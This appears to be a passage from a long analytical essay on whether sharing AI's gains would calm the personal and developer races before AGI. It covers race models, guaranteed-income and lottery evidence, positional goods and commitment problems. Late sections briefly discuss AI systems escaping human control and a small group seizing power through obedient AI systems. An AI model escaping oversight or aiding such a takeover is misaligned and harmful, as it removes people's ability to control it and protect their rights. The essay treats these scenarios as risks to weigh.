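Suppose the government divides half the AI labour equally among households and the other half in proportion to wealth. A household that is 10 percent richer would then get 5 percent more AI labour instead of 10 percent. For small differences in wealth, this is the same as lowering λ from 1 to 0.5. If nothing else changed, the extra reason to save would be half as strong, just as the players in Tullock's raffle spend half as much when they share half the prize.

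But other things would change, because households that save less also consume more and hold less capital. Maresca's results show that the response can be far from proportional. Raising λ from 1 to 4 would quadruple the extra value if nothing else changed, yet it adds only one or two percentage points to the one-year interest rate. Halving λ might therefore also reduce the race by much less than half. Testing this would require running the model with λ between 0 and 1.

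### The race between AI developers

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), concerns developers, who can get ahead by neglecting safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

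A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity*. Enmity runs from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety is:

winner's safety = capability lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the second-place team's. The leader's safety is then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so there is a 75 percent chance of disaster.

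If the leader were more careful, the second team would overtake it. At the leader's current level of safety, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.05 to win. It would then have about a 5 percent chance of success, worth 0.05. If it stays behind, the leader has a 25 percent chance of success. The leader's success would be worth 0.2 to the second team, so staying behind is also worth 0.05, and the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, overtaking would be worth 0.1 and staying behind only 0.06.

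Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise to donate part of the winnings. The *pledged share* is the fraction that the winner gives away. *Donation enmity* measures how much the firms dislike the causes that receive the money. At 0, a firm values the donations as highly as its own profits, and at 1 it considers them as bad as a disaster. The promise reduces the enmity that matters for the race:

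effective enmity = enmity × (1 − pledged share) / (1 − pledged share × donation enmity)

winner's safety = capability lead / effective enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a pledged share of 0.5 and donation enmity of 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.444. The winner's safety rises to 0.2 / 0.444 = 0.45, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 55 percent. Each firm now gets something it values even if it loses, so it has less reason to take risks to get ahead.

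The table gives the results for other pledges. The last column is the chance of success multiplied by the value of what the winner keeps and donates.

| Pledged share | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9.8% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 79% | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The winner does better by giving away 79 percent of the prize than by keeping all of it, because if the winner were to keep everything, the prize would probably never exist. A pledge of 9.8 percent, the effective rate in the Windfall Clause example, has almost no effect.

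Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain from a strong pledge, and more often when the race is more dangerous. In one case, two firms with enmity of 0.5 don't yet know which will lead. Both would benefit from pledging everything if donation enmity were no higher than 0.4. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm is bound by it alone. The main exception to this benefit is a firm with such a large lead that it can already be fully safe. It would gain nothing from the pledge and would have to give away part of its winnings.

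These results rest on strong assumptions: firms choose their level of safety once, any gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, all firms feel the same enmity towards one another, and the winner keeps its promise. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple and suggest refinements, such as letting the level of enmity vary between teams.

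The model by Bova and colleagues also assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally, which matters for the earlier objection to clauses that let chief executives direct the money. Suppose instead that the winner values the donations as much as its own profits, while the loser is as unhappy with them as with the winner keeping the money. Repeating the calculation with a 50 percent pledge gives a safety of 0.25, the same as with no clause. If the loser considered the winner's causes as bad as a disaster, safety would fall to 0.22. The clause reduces the danger only if the money goes to beneficiaries that the losing firms also value, which is a strong argument for naming them in advance.

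### Why results about firms don't carry over to individuals

These results don't show that sharing would calm individuals too, because the firms in the model slow down for a reason that individuals don't have. A firm that cuts its safety to win may destroy the prize, so it has to weigh its chance of winning against the chance of disaster. One person who buys AI shares or works weekends has almost no effect on the chance of disaster. That person gives up time and money, as in Tullock's raffle, which has no jump from 0.25 to full safety. Risk-neutral players in the raffle who share 79 percent of the prize still spend 21 percent of what they spent before.

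A donation to malaria prevention makes losing less painful for a firm's leaders if they care about that cause. But however low its donation enmity, it does not raise the floor for someone who fears having no income after AGI.

A handful of firms can also sign a contract that takes effect only when all of them have joined. The people in the personal race can't do this, because there are too many of them and new ones can enter at any time. If half of them agreed to stop competing, the others would have a better chance of winning. People in the race would need a government or the AI companies to share out the prize, and each person would still have to decide, before any money arrived, how hard to compete.

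## What a secure income does to striving: evidence from transfers, lotteries and contests

Many people already receive money whether or not they work. Their behaviour is the best evidence of how a guaranteed share of AI's gains might affect the personal race, since nobody has yet received a dividend from AGI.

A secure income might reduce the desperate effort in the personal race and increase the ambitious effort. Someone who no longer fears eviction can turn down a second job or a dangerous gamble, but can also afford to quit a dull job, hold out for a better one or start a company.

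### How much people work

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) analyses the most detailed American evidence, a trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch. Two nonprofits paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people selected at random, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900, and the larger payment equalled roughly 40 percent of that.

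According to the January 2026 revision of the paper, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, or around 5 percent. They worked about 1.3 hours less each week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, it earned 28 cents less. Most of the freed time went to leisure.

The effect on employment is less certain. Recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job according to surveys, and 6.6 points less likely according to employers' reports to the states. The paper's preferred estimate, which combines the two, is 4.1 points. An older abstract that still circulates, for example on Marginal Revolution, gives 2.0 points.

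Smaller payments have had less effect. Vivalt and colleagues cite a scheme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year, and another that paid new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither had a detectable effect on employment.

Lotteries can show what happens when people receive much more. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age to official records. They compared players who had the same chance of winning a given prize, such as people with equal numbers of tickets in the same draw, so only luck determined who won large sums. Most prizes were small, but almost 1,500 exceeded a million kronor, or about $140,000.

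A prize of that size reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5 percent of the average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share with a job fell by 2 percentage points. One of the lotteries paid some winners in monthly instalments of roughly $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years, which is closer to a guaranteed income than any of the American trials. The same standard model of work and saving fitted the responses of both these winners and those who won a lump sum.

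A trial or a lottery pays only a few people in any town, but Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a dividend every year since 1982, usually more than $1,000 each since 1996. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) study its effects. They had no group of Alaskans without the dividend to use as a comparison, so they compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began.

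Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, and some people who had not worked before may have taken part-time jobs. In a 2017 survey they cite, 55 percent of Alaskans thought the dividend had no effect on people's willingness to work, 21 percent thought it had a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one.

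Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend had two effects that roughly cancelled out. From the Swedish results, they calculate that the extra money should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. That should have raised employment by about 1 point. The second effect might disappear after AGI, when a busier restaurant could add machines instead of waiters.

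These results suggest that a modest AI dividend would hardly change how much people work. The Sanders fund would pay about as much as Alaska's. Individual recipients in the OpenResearch trial earned 16 cents less for every dollar they received, and at that rate a payment of $1,030 a year would reduce earnings by about $165. Swedish lottery winners earned about 1.1 percent of their prize less each year, which for a $20,600 share of the fund would be about $227. Either amount is a day or two of pay for many workers.

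### Better jobs and new businesses

A guaranteed income might affect the kind of work people look for more than how long they work. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial were more likely than the control group to apply for jobs, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group's 5.5. The difference in the number of applications was no longer statistically significant once Vivalt and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months.

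Recipients do not seem to have used the extra time to hold out for better-paid or more pleasant jobs. Their hourly wages were 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out an increase of more than 58 cents. Their answers to detailed questions about training, stability, benefits and daily life at work showed no improvement either.

The money made people more interested in business. Recipients became more willing to take financial risks, and more of them had an idea for a company or expected to start one within five years. But the estimated rise in business activity was close to zero, though the data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points. The effect grew over time and came close to statistical significance in the third year. The businesses people started were small. For example, one person printed T-shirts, and another bought a vending machine for an apartment block.

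Swedish lottery winners became less enterprising, if anything. A $140,000 prize reduced income from self-employment by 7.7 percent of its average, a larger relative fall than in wages. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry. By contrast, Cesarini and colleagues note, several earlier studies found that windfalls led more people into self-employment. The Swedish players were nearly 49 on average, so many may not have wanted to start again, and a younger group might behave differently.

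There is fair evidence that a secure income makes people more willing to take risks, and little evidence that it turns many of them into founders. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that a universal stake would send more people into the race. But a much larger stake might pay for an AI start-up, which $1,000 a month can't.

### Risks that only desperate people take

We learn little from hours and job applications about people who would do almost anything to avoid ruin. In *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, De Courson and Nettle (2021) model such people mathematically. Its central assumption is that everyone has a *desperation threshold*, the minimum wealth they need to avoid ruin. In a rich country, this might be the point at which someone can no longer pay the rent.

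In each round of the model, a person can work alone, cooperate with a group or try to steal what a group produces. Working alone leaves them where they were. Cooperating gains 0.2 units, or loses 1 unit if somebody steals from the group. An attempt to steal gains 5 units two times out of three and otherwise loses 10, so on average it gains nothing.

The table shows the choices of someone 2 units below the threshold, ignoring the model's small random changes in wealth.

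| Action | Where the person ends up | Chance of getting above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | −2 | None |
| Cooperate | −1.8, or −3 if someone steals | None |
| Steal | +3, or −12 if caught | Two in three |

For someone below the threshold, stealing is the only way to get above it in one round, and getting caught makes a disastrous situation only slightly worse, so harsher punishment does little to deter them. People well above the threshold have more to lose and do better by cooperating, as long as they can trust the others. In simulated populations of 500, if roughly a tenth or more steal at the start, trust collapses and nobody cooperates. Dividing the same total wealth more equally can prevent this because fewer people start out desperate.

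De Courson and Nettle simulated lower inequality, not a guaranteed floor, but their numbers suggest what a floor would do. If everyone received 8 units, the person in the table would rise from −2 to 6. Stealing would still gain them nothing on average, and failure would now drop them to −4, below the threshold, so they would have no good reason to steal.

The result changes if the state guarantees everyone 6 units *whatever they do*, and tops up anyone who gambles and loses. Stealing would then take this person to 11 units two times out of three and leave them at 6 otherwise, for an average gain of about 3.3. The guarantee removes the need to gamble, but also the fear of losing. De Courson and Nettle find a related pattern when punishment is so mild or so rare that stealing brings a net gain on average: both the desperate and the comfortable steal, while people in the middle hold back because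 they couldn't absorb the loss if caught.

In the real world, prison would still deter theft, but it doesn't deter legal gambles such as leaving a steady job to join a start-up or putting all one's savings into one AI company. An income floor that people can't lose would make these gambles safer, so it could calm the most frightened people in the race and embolden the others.

The height of the income floor matters too. De Courson and Nettle think it reasonable to assume that the threshold rises with a society's average wealth, because people judge what they need partly by what others have. If so, a payment that would prevent desperation today might be too small in a society that AGI had made much richer.

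Experiments support the central idea. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) turned the model into an online game, which about 1,000 British and American adults played for real money in four studies. In the third study, some players lost 20 cents for every round in which they had fewer than 200 points. These players' odds of stealing were 3.3 times as high when they fell below 200, while falling below 200 made no difference for players who faced no penalty. A good floor would do roughly the same thing as removing the penalty.

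Other predictions had less support. Harsher punishment seemed to reduce stealing somewhat, but the evidence was weak. Giving some players fewer points at the start did not clearly increase stealing over a whole game, perhaps because many of them soon caught up.

Outside the laboratory, the Eastern Band of Cherokee, a Native American group in which many people were poor, began sharing its casino profits among its members. De Courson and Nettle report that minor offending fell markedly among young people in the households that received the money. Jones and Marinescu cite a study of the same payments, which found no reduction in work. In this case, a secure income seems to have reduced desperate acts without reducing ordinary effort.

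A more recent test, *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025), surveyed 472 French and British adults monthly. Each survey asked people to choose between a 50 percent chance of €800 and various certain sums. The study also measured how much people feared destitution or the loss of their home or job. In the most fearful 5 percent of responses, 12 percent preferred the gamble even to a certain sum larger than its average payoff, compared with 6 percent of all responses. But 24 percent refused every gamble, compared with 17 percent overall. Insecurity seems to make some people reckless and others extremely cautious, and de Courson and colleagues expect a strong safety net to reduce both extremes.

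The predicted pattern was clearer for people's fears than for their income after bills, and one of the two statistical methods did not confirm it even for fears. If the link is real, it could apply to well-paid people in the personal race. An engineer who expects AGI to make human labour worthless may feel close to the threshold despite a large salary, and a floor they trusted could help. Anxious people may also both report more fear and make more extreme choices, in which case money alone would change less.

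### Paying too much to win

People can also overspend in a contest without being desperate. Sheremeta reviews 30 experiments that used laboratory versions of Tullock's raffle. In 28 of them, participants overspent by a statistically significant amount, ranging from 10 to 256 percent.

It tends to grow with the number of players. The table shows how much of the prize's value each group spent in total, calculated from the results of one experiment that Sheremeta describes.

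| Players | Total spending in theory | Total spending in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the prize | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 293% |

The nine players together spent almost three times what the prize was worth. The personal race has far more than nine contestants, so this result is worrying, but confusion explains part of the overspending. In another experiment, groups of four competed for a prize of 120 units, and in theory each player should have spent 22.5. Players who started with 60 units spent 29.3 on average, and those who started with 40 spent 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 they would have averaged by choosing at random. An engineer choosing a career has more time to think than a laboratory volunteer, and much more at stake, so may be less confused.

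Sheremeta mentions another possible reason for the difference, which is that people with more money may be more willing to spend it, as Schroyen and Treich's model predicts for some contests. But earlier work that Chowdhury and Marini (2024) re-examine found that overspending in the 30 experiments rises and then falls as players' starting money grows relative to the prize.

Where money comes from also affects how much people spend on competing. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* reports an experiment in which players overspent by about 11 to 16 percent less when they had to earn their starting money than when they received it as a windfall. A dividend from AI would feel more like a windfall than like wages, so people who used it to get ahead might spend it more freely.

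Some players overspend for reasons other than money. In the experiment where more than 40 percent of players spent money on a final contest with no prize, they had already played 30 rounds for a real prize, and the experimenter had told them explicitly that the last contest had none. Those who spent more on the final contest also tended to have spent more in the earlier rounds.

People don't overspend in every kind of contest. Sheremeta notes that in experiments on tournaments, where the player with the best result wins, average effort is close to what theory predicts. Competition for jobs at leading AI companies resembles a tournament, so it may involve less overspending.

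These experiments also did not give players a true income floor, because players could spend their starting money on the contest. In several experiments, players lost money on average.

### A chance that may not come again

The sums in these studies are tiny compared with the fortunes that people in the personal race hope to make. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 each. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial got $36,000 over three years, while the investor Deedy Das described fortunes of more than $20 million.

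The OpenResearch participants also probably included few people choosing between job offers from AI companies. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, lists 42 percent of them as unemployed and 32 percent as having a disability.

It is unclear whether richer people would respond more strongly or less strongly. In the trial, participants above the poverty line seem to have reduced their earnings more than those below it, but participants with a university degree seem to have reduced theirs less than those without one. In Sweden, the response was about the same at every level of education.

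The trial was also temporary. Its effects grew over the three years and then seemed to shrink as the payments neared their end, when recipients took more steps to find work. If the money had been permanent, they might have cut back on work further. This objection doesn't apply to Alaska's dividend or the Swedish prizes, and the effects there were modest too.

The most important difference between these studies and the race before AGI is that everyone in the studies could later change their mind about how much to work. A recipient who spent an extra month out of work could look for a job the next month, and a lottery winner who cut back to four days a week could usually go back to five. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone's position permanent would think a month off could set them back for life.

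That belief could make a floor either more or less effective. The floor would be worth more, because without it people who lost the contest could never work their way out of poverty. But people would also lose more by slowing down, because they could not catch up later. The first effect would probably matter to people who mainly fear poverty, and the second to people who want to be rich. None of the studies here tested a last chance at a permanent position, so the relative strength of the two effects is a guess.

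Participants in these studies also had the money, or could count on the next payment, when they decided how much to work. None of the studies tested whether people would slow down for a promise of money after AGI, and participants weren't asked whether a guaranteed share of AI's gains would change their career or investment plans. A closer test would give half of a group of engineers considering jobs at AI companies a legally binding right to a future income, then count how many in each half still applied.

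## Rank, power and safety: what shared money may not supply

An engineer with a legal right to a future income might still rush to join an AI company. The case for sharing assumes that once everyone is well provided for, people have no other equally strong reason to keep racing. At least three motives could survive a very large dividend: people may want to rank above others, to influence what happens, or to be safe from whoever holds power.

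### Goods that growth cannot multiply

A positional good is something whose value depends on having more of it than others, such as rank or the best-placed land. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Factories can make more cars and coats, but a richer society doesn't get more senior posts or quiet beaches per person. Hirsch compared the competition for such things to a crowd at a parade, where one person can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, they all get tired without seeing any better.

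A dividend can't add to the supply of these goods. Suppose 1,000 families want the 100 houses on a stretch of coast. If every family receives an extra $50,000 a year, the richest 100 can still outbid the rest, and the houses cost more.

AGI could make the few things that stay scarce even more expensive. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old objects to soar in value if humanity spreads through space, because nobody can make more of them. He writes that unequal ownership of prestige goods "doesn't sound like a particularly malign form of inequality." He may be right, but people can still compete hard for things they don't need.

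The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people mostly compare themselves with those around them, such as colleagues and neighbours. He used this to explain why workers' pay varies less within a firm than their output does. The best workers accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they enjoy being at the top, and the firm pays the weakest a little extra to make up for being at the bottom.

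If Frank is right, a national dividend would do little to reduce the rivalry among AI founders, because they compare themselves with other founders. Separating rich and poor would not end rivalry either. Alexander imagines a future in which people with similar fortunes live on the same planets, so that hardly anyone meets a person much richer or poorer. Even then, people on each planet could still compete for the best places to live.

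### Half the income, but twice what others have

In the best-known survey on this question, *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds.

| | Your income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|
| World A | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| World B | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Prices were the same in World A and World B. Half the respondents chose World A, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of others. Respondents cared even more about relative position when asked about physical attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holidays.

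Later surveys found a similar pattern. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that relative position mattered a great deal for income and cars, but little or not at all for leisure. The division was less clear in Costa Rica, where Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, found that relative position mattered somewhat even for holidays and insurance, and that people also cared about how good their car or house was in absolute terms.

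In the personal race, someone who works every weekend gives up leisure, which is valuable whatever the neighbours do, for income that is valuable partly because the neighbours have less. If everyone works weekends, they all lose leisure and nobody moves ahead. Frank's preferred remedy is a steep tax on high spending, which, unlike a cheque for everyone, would make this kind of competition more expensive.

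The survey's choices were hypothetical, and some respondents may have suspected that $100,000 wouldn't buy much among people with $200,000, whatever the survey promised about prices. Evidence from behaviour is firmer. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the typical colleague in a similar job became less satisfied and more likely to look for other work, while those who earned more were unaffected. Many of these people had secure jobs and nobody's pay had changed, so a dislike of being behind can evidently make people restless without any threat of poverty.

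### Alexander's argument that the scramble is a waste

Alexander thinks people should give up the race even if nobody passes a law to share AI's gains. In Astral Codex Ten, he describes two likely futures, extinction and enormous plenty for everyone, with a "tiny shoreline" between them where a few oligarchs own nearly everything. Money made in the next few years would determine a person's place only in that middle case.

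Even there, Alexander argues, an unlucky person would be fine, because some of the winners would give away part of their wealth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged a tenth of his, so in Alexander's half-joking worst case each of us owns a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. That may even be an underestimate. Our galaxy has around 400 billion stars, and a tenth of them divided among eight billion people would be five stars each.

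*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essay that prompted Alexander's earlier piece, reaches a similar conclusion with smaller sums. If American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take four years in an economy that doubled every three months.

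Four years is a long time to wait without wages. People who live on donations have no right to them and depend on the donors' goodwill, which gives them a reason to stay close to the donors. Alexander's argument works best for the readers he addresses, well-off people in Silicon Valley who could support themselves while they wait.

He then argues that if the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to change the world, because anyone who could still change it later could get paid to do so, or not to. This doesn't quite follow, since a voter can help decide an election without being able to sell the vote.

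Alexander argues that if humanity fills millions of galaxies, a vast number of historians will study the few billion people who lived through the arrival of AGI, and even a small good deed could be remembered for ages. His example is Veronica, who according to Christian tradition handed Jesus a cloth on the way to his crucifixion. Churches are named after her, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year is forgotten. Alexander would rather see people make art, give to a cause, join the public debate or discover something than spend the years before AGI trying to end up slightly richer.

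A person who accepted all this might still be in a hurry, because Alexander replaces the deadline for getting rich with one for being remembered. But much of the new effort would be useful to others, and a guaranteed income could help by letting people leave lucrative jobs they don't believe in. This is a better argument for sharing than the claim that everyone would relax.

### Permanent claims on the galaxies

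*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is an almost perfect test of the premise, because everyone in it becomes rich while inequality becomes permanent. It describes what a group of forecasters think governments *should* do. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and they delay building AI far beyond human ability until 2040. As AI takes over office work, the American government pays every citizen a dividend tied to the growing supply of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The 2035 payment is more than 1,500 times what the Sanders fund would pay.

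The disputed part is an epilogue about who gets the rest of the universe. Alexander explains that the forecasters kept it out of the main text because they feared that details about auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, people everywhere receive claims on resources in space and may trade them for assets on Earth. People who were rich before AGI can therefore buy other people's galaxies and keep their lead forever. The epilogue presents this as tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards.

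Critics reply that differences in wealth would affect how long people live. A tenth mansion adds little to a first, but more energy could keep a person or a digital mind alive for longer, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. On this view, an owner of a thousand galaxies would live a thousand times as long as an owner of one, because of how wealth happened to be divided in the decade when AGI arrived.

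If that is right, extra wealth never loses its value, and a guaranteed minimum does not narrow the gap, as with the linear utility in the earlier example. But few people plan that far ahead. For someone who values each year 1 percent less than the one before, a year of life a thousand years from now is worth about one twenty-thousandth of a year today. The argument could persuade only people who care about the remote future nearly as much as the present.

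Critics also worry that the epilogue makes the personal race worse now, and gives people a reason to take reckless bets and oppose safety rules that might delay their payout. The forecasters share a version of this worry, and warn that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years competing for position instead of cooperating. They suggest, among other things, reserving 10 percent of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. Critics doubt that this would help, because frightened people tend to accumulate what they can, and a reward for altruism is easy to game.

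How much the rich could buy up is uncertain. The reachable universe contains matter equal to roughly 20 billion galaxies like ours, or 2.5 for each person alive. If all of it cost as much as everything people own today, a galaxy would sell for about $25,000 and one person's share for $62,500. Someone with $100 billion could then buy the shares of 1.6 million people. But a citizen with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would receive about $62,500 every two weeks and would have little reason to sell so cheaply. A large dividend would therefore slow the concentration critics fear, although buyers' fortunes would also be growing, so they could offer more.

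Critics propose banning the sale of these claims, much as a ban on selling would protect personal capital, or leaving most of space unallocated for now. The forecasters have suggested a similar scheme in which people receive a tenth of the resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Instalments would ease the personal race more than a single division would, because nobody would face a last chance to secure a share.

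One of the forecasters, answering other criticisms of the epilogue, defended it as an attempt to be concrete. He thought that in practice humanity should mostly leave such questions to AI systems wise enough to settle them. This makes the epilogue less of a commitment, but it also gives people today no firm rule to rely on.

### Whether rich people with fixed ranks would still race

Nobody would have a reason to compete for ranks that could no longer change, so all the competition would take place before they became fixed. A dividend paid before then could even add to the competition, because people could spend it on claims to galaxies.

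How much a dividend would calm them depends on whether they mind being far behind or simply ranking lower. Suppose one person has $100,000 a year and another has $10 million, a hundred times as much. If both also receive $1.6 million a year, the richer one has only about seven times as much. Someone who minds being far behind should feel much better, but someone who minds ranking lower has gained nothing. The Harvard survey can't separate these two concerns, because people in World B were both below everyone else and far below them.

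Ranks might also keep changing after AGI. Alexander imagines everyone receiving $50,000 a year while investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. A person who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. Equal payments would not keep people equal for long, and the race would continue through saving. But people who had fallen behind before AGI could start to catch up, at least with those just above them, so they would have less reason to panic now.

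Some people in a very rich society would probably still race. How many is unknown, because nobody has surveyed people on how they would choose between ranks if even the lowest came with $1.6 million a year. Those who continued would most likely be people who are already well off and competing hard today, because fear of poverty drives them least.

### A say in what happens

Some people want money or a job at an AI company so they can influence how the technology turns out. The essay that Alexander answered is less about poverty than about losing such influence. Today a country needs educated and fairly free workers to be rich, and those workers have used their importance to demand votes and a share of the wealth. If AI did the work, governments would have less reason to listen to them. People without capital could then live comfortably but have no chance of affecting anything beyond their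 own circle.

A dividend is a weak way to supply political influence, which depends partly on a person's resources relative to others'. If every donor gives twice as much, no candidate gains an advantage. Richer contestants may spend more, as Schroyen and Treich's model predicts for contests over prestige.

Institutions could give people influence more directly. Alexander suggests that governments check what each AI company tells its systems to do when the company's wishes conflict with the law or an elected government. If the systems would side with the government, and the government stayed democratic, voters could still tax large fortunes after AGI, so an ordinary person's vote would keep its value.

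*AI 2040* goes further by putting AI systems in charge of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons, once researchers are very sure the systems are trustworthy. The systems would refuse to help anyone stage a coup, and human leaders would keep making ordinary policy. This would protect citizens' say in government without making anyone richer, but people would have to build systems that deserve such trust and know that they had succeeded.

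### Whether a fortune would protect its owner

Many people who hurry to get rich want money as protection, because they don't know what the world will be like after AGI and assume the rich will be safer in it. But wealth protects people only while somebody enforces their ownership. A share is a database entry backed by courts and police, and AGI could change who commands the police.

If AI systems escaped human control, they might have no reason to respect people's shares, even if they dealt fairly with one another. If a small group instead seized power by controlling the systems, it could confiscate whatever it wanted, and rich people outside the group would be obvious targets because they could finance a rival.

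After Sulla took Rome by force in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property he would seize. Plutarch tells of Quintus Aurelius, who kept out of politics but found his name on the list and realised that he would be killed for his country estate.

The later history of Rome gives a slower example of how a class can secure nearly all the property and then lose power to its own defenders. Over several centuries, the great landowners of the western empire turned many free farmers into labourers tied to the soil, but they depended on soldiers they did not command. By the eighth century, military rulers had replaced them as the governing class in almost every part of the west. The parallel is loose, because some families adapted and the change took far longer than anyone expects the arrival of AGI to take.

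Early wealth might count for little in good futures too. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax idle fortunes heavily once the economy no longer needed investors to keep growing. An AI system that cared about everyone would have no obvious reason to preserve the 2026 distribution of shares. A fortune made now would pay off fully only if ordinary property law survived and nobody redistributed much wealth.

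There is a serious case that property would survive. AI companies train their systems to serve customers and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted to use them for a private takeover would need to get help from safety staff or get past them, and would also have to get past colleagues, shareholders and the government. The attempt would risk prison for someone already assured of enormous wealth. The people best placed to change the system are mostly rich and benefit from it. If AGI arrived quickly, there might not be time to replace money with anything else.

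This defence is stronger against one rogue executive than against a whole company, or a company and a government acting together. AI Futures Project expects that, without an international agreement, a tiny group or a single person could control the only superintelligent systems for some months, even if developers succeed in making AI systems obedient. Property in space would be especially hard to defend. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so no central authority could punish the attacker in time. Settlers would have to take the enforcement system with them, and everyone's claims would depend on whoever designed that system.

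Tullock's raffle gives a rough idea of how much these doubts should weaken the personal race. Ten people competing for a $10 million gap spend $900,000 each. If they believe property has only a 40 percent chance of surviving, and that money is worthless if it doesn't, the gap is worth $4 million to them and each spends $360,000.

Like the fortune, a dividend would help only in the 40 percent of cases where laws still worked. Someone who mainly fears a seizure of power therefore gains little from a promise of income, however large. That person needs limits on what any company, official or AI system can do.

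Frightened people may also still value money because it could make them safer. If a fortune raised someone's chance of surviving a takeover from 50 to 51 percent, perhaps by paying for a move to a safer country, that could matter more to them than any luxury. Others may decide that money won't save them but friends might, and look for a job close to the people most likely to win. An engineer who thinks this way could receive $1.6 million a year and still want such a job.

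## Whether people could rely on the promise

A large enough dividend might satisfy people who hurry because they fear poverty, but only if they expect to receive it. Most of the money would come after AGI had made their work unnecessary. By then they could not go on strike to demand it, and whoever had promised it might no longer need anything from them.

### Promises made under pressure

Economists call this a commitment problem. Someone makes a promise while it helps them, and later has no reason to keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use the idea in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* to explain why rich elites in 19th-century Europe gave poor people the vote, even though poor voters would probably tax them.

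In their model, an elite governs and the poor majority can't vote. In some years the poor can organise a revolution, and in other years they can't. When a revolution threatens, the elite can hand over money, but it will stop paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. The model's equations imply how much such a promise is worth, as a fraction of a transfer that never stops:

value of the promise = 1 − β × (1 − q)

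Here q is the chance that a revolution threatens in any given year, and β (beta) is what a dollar next year is worth today. In the table, β is 0.9.

| Chance of a threat in a given year | Value of the promise, compared with a permanent transfer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 0% | 10% |

In the last row, the poor get this year's payment and nothing afterwards.

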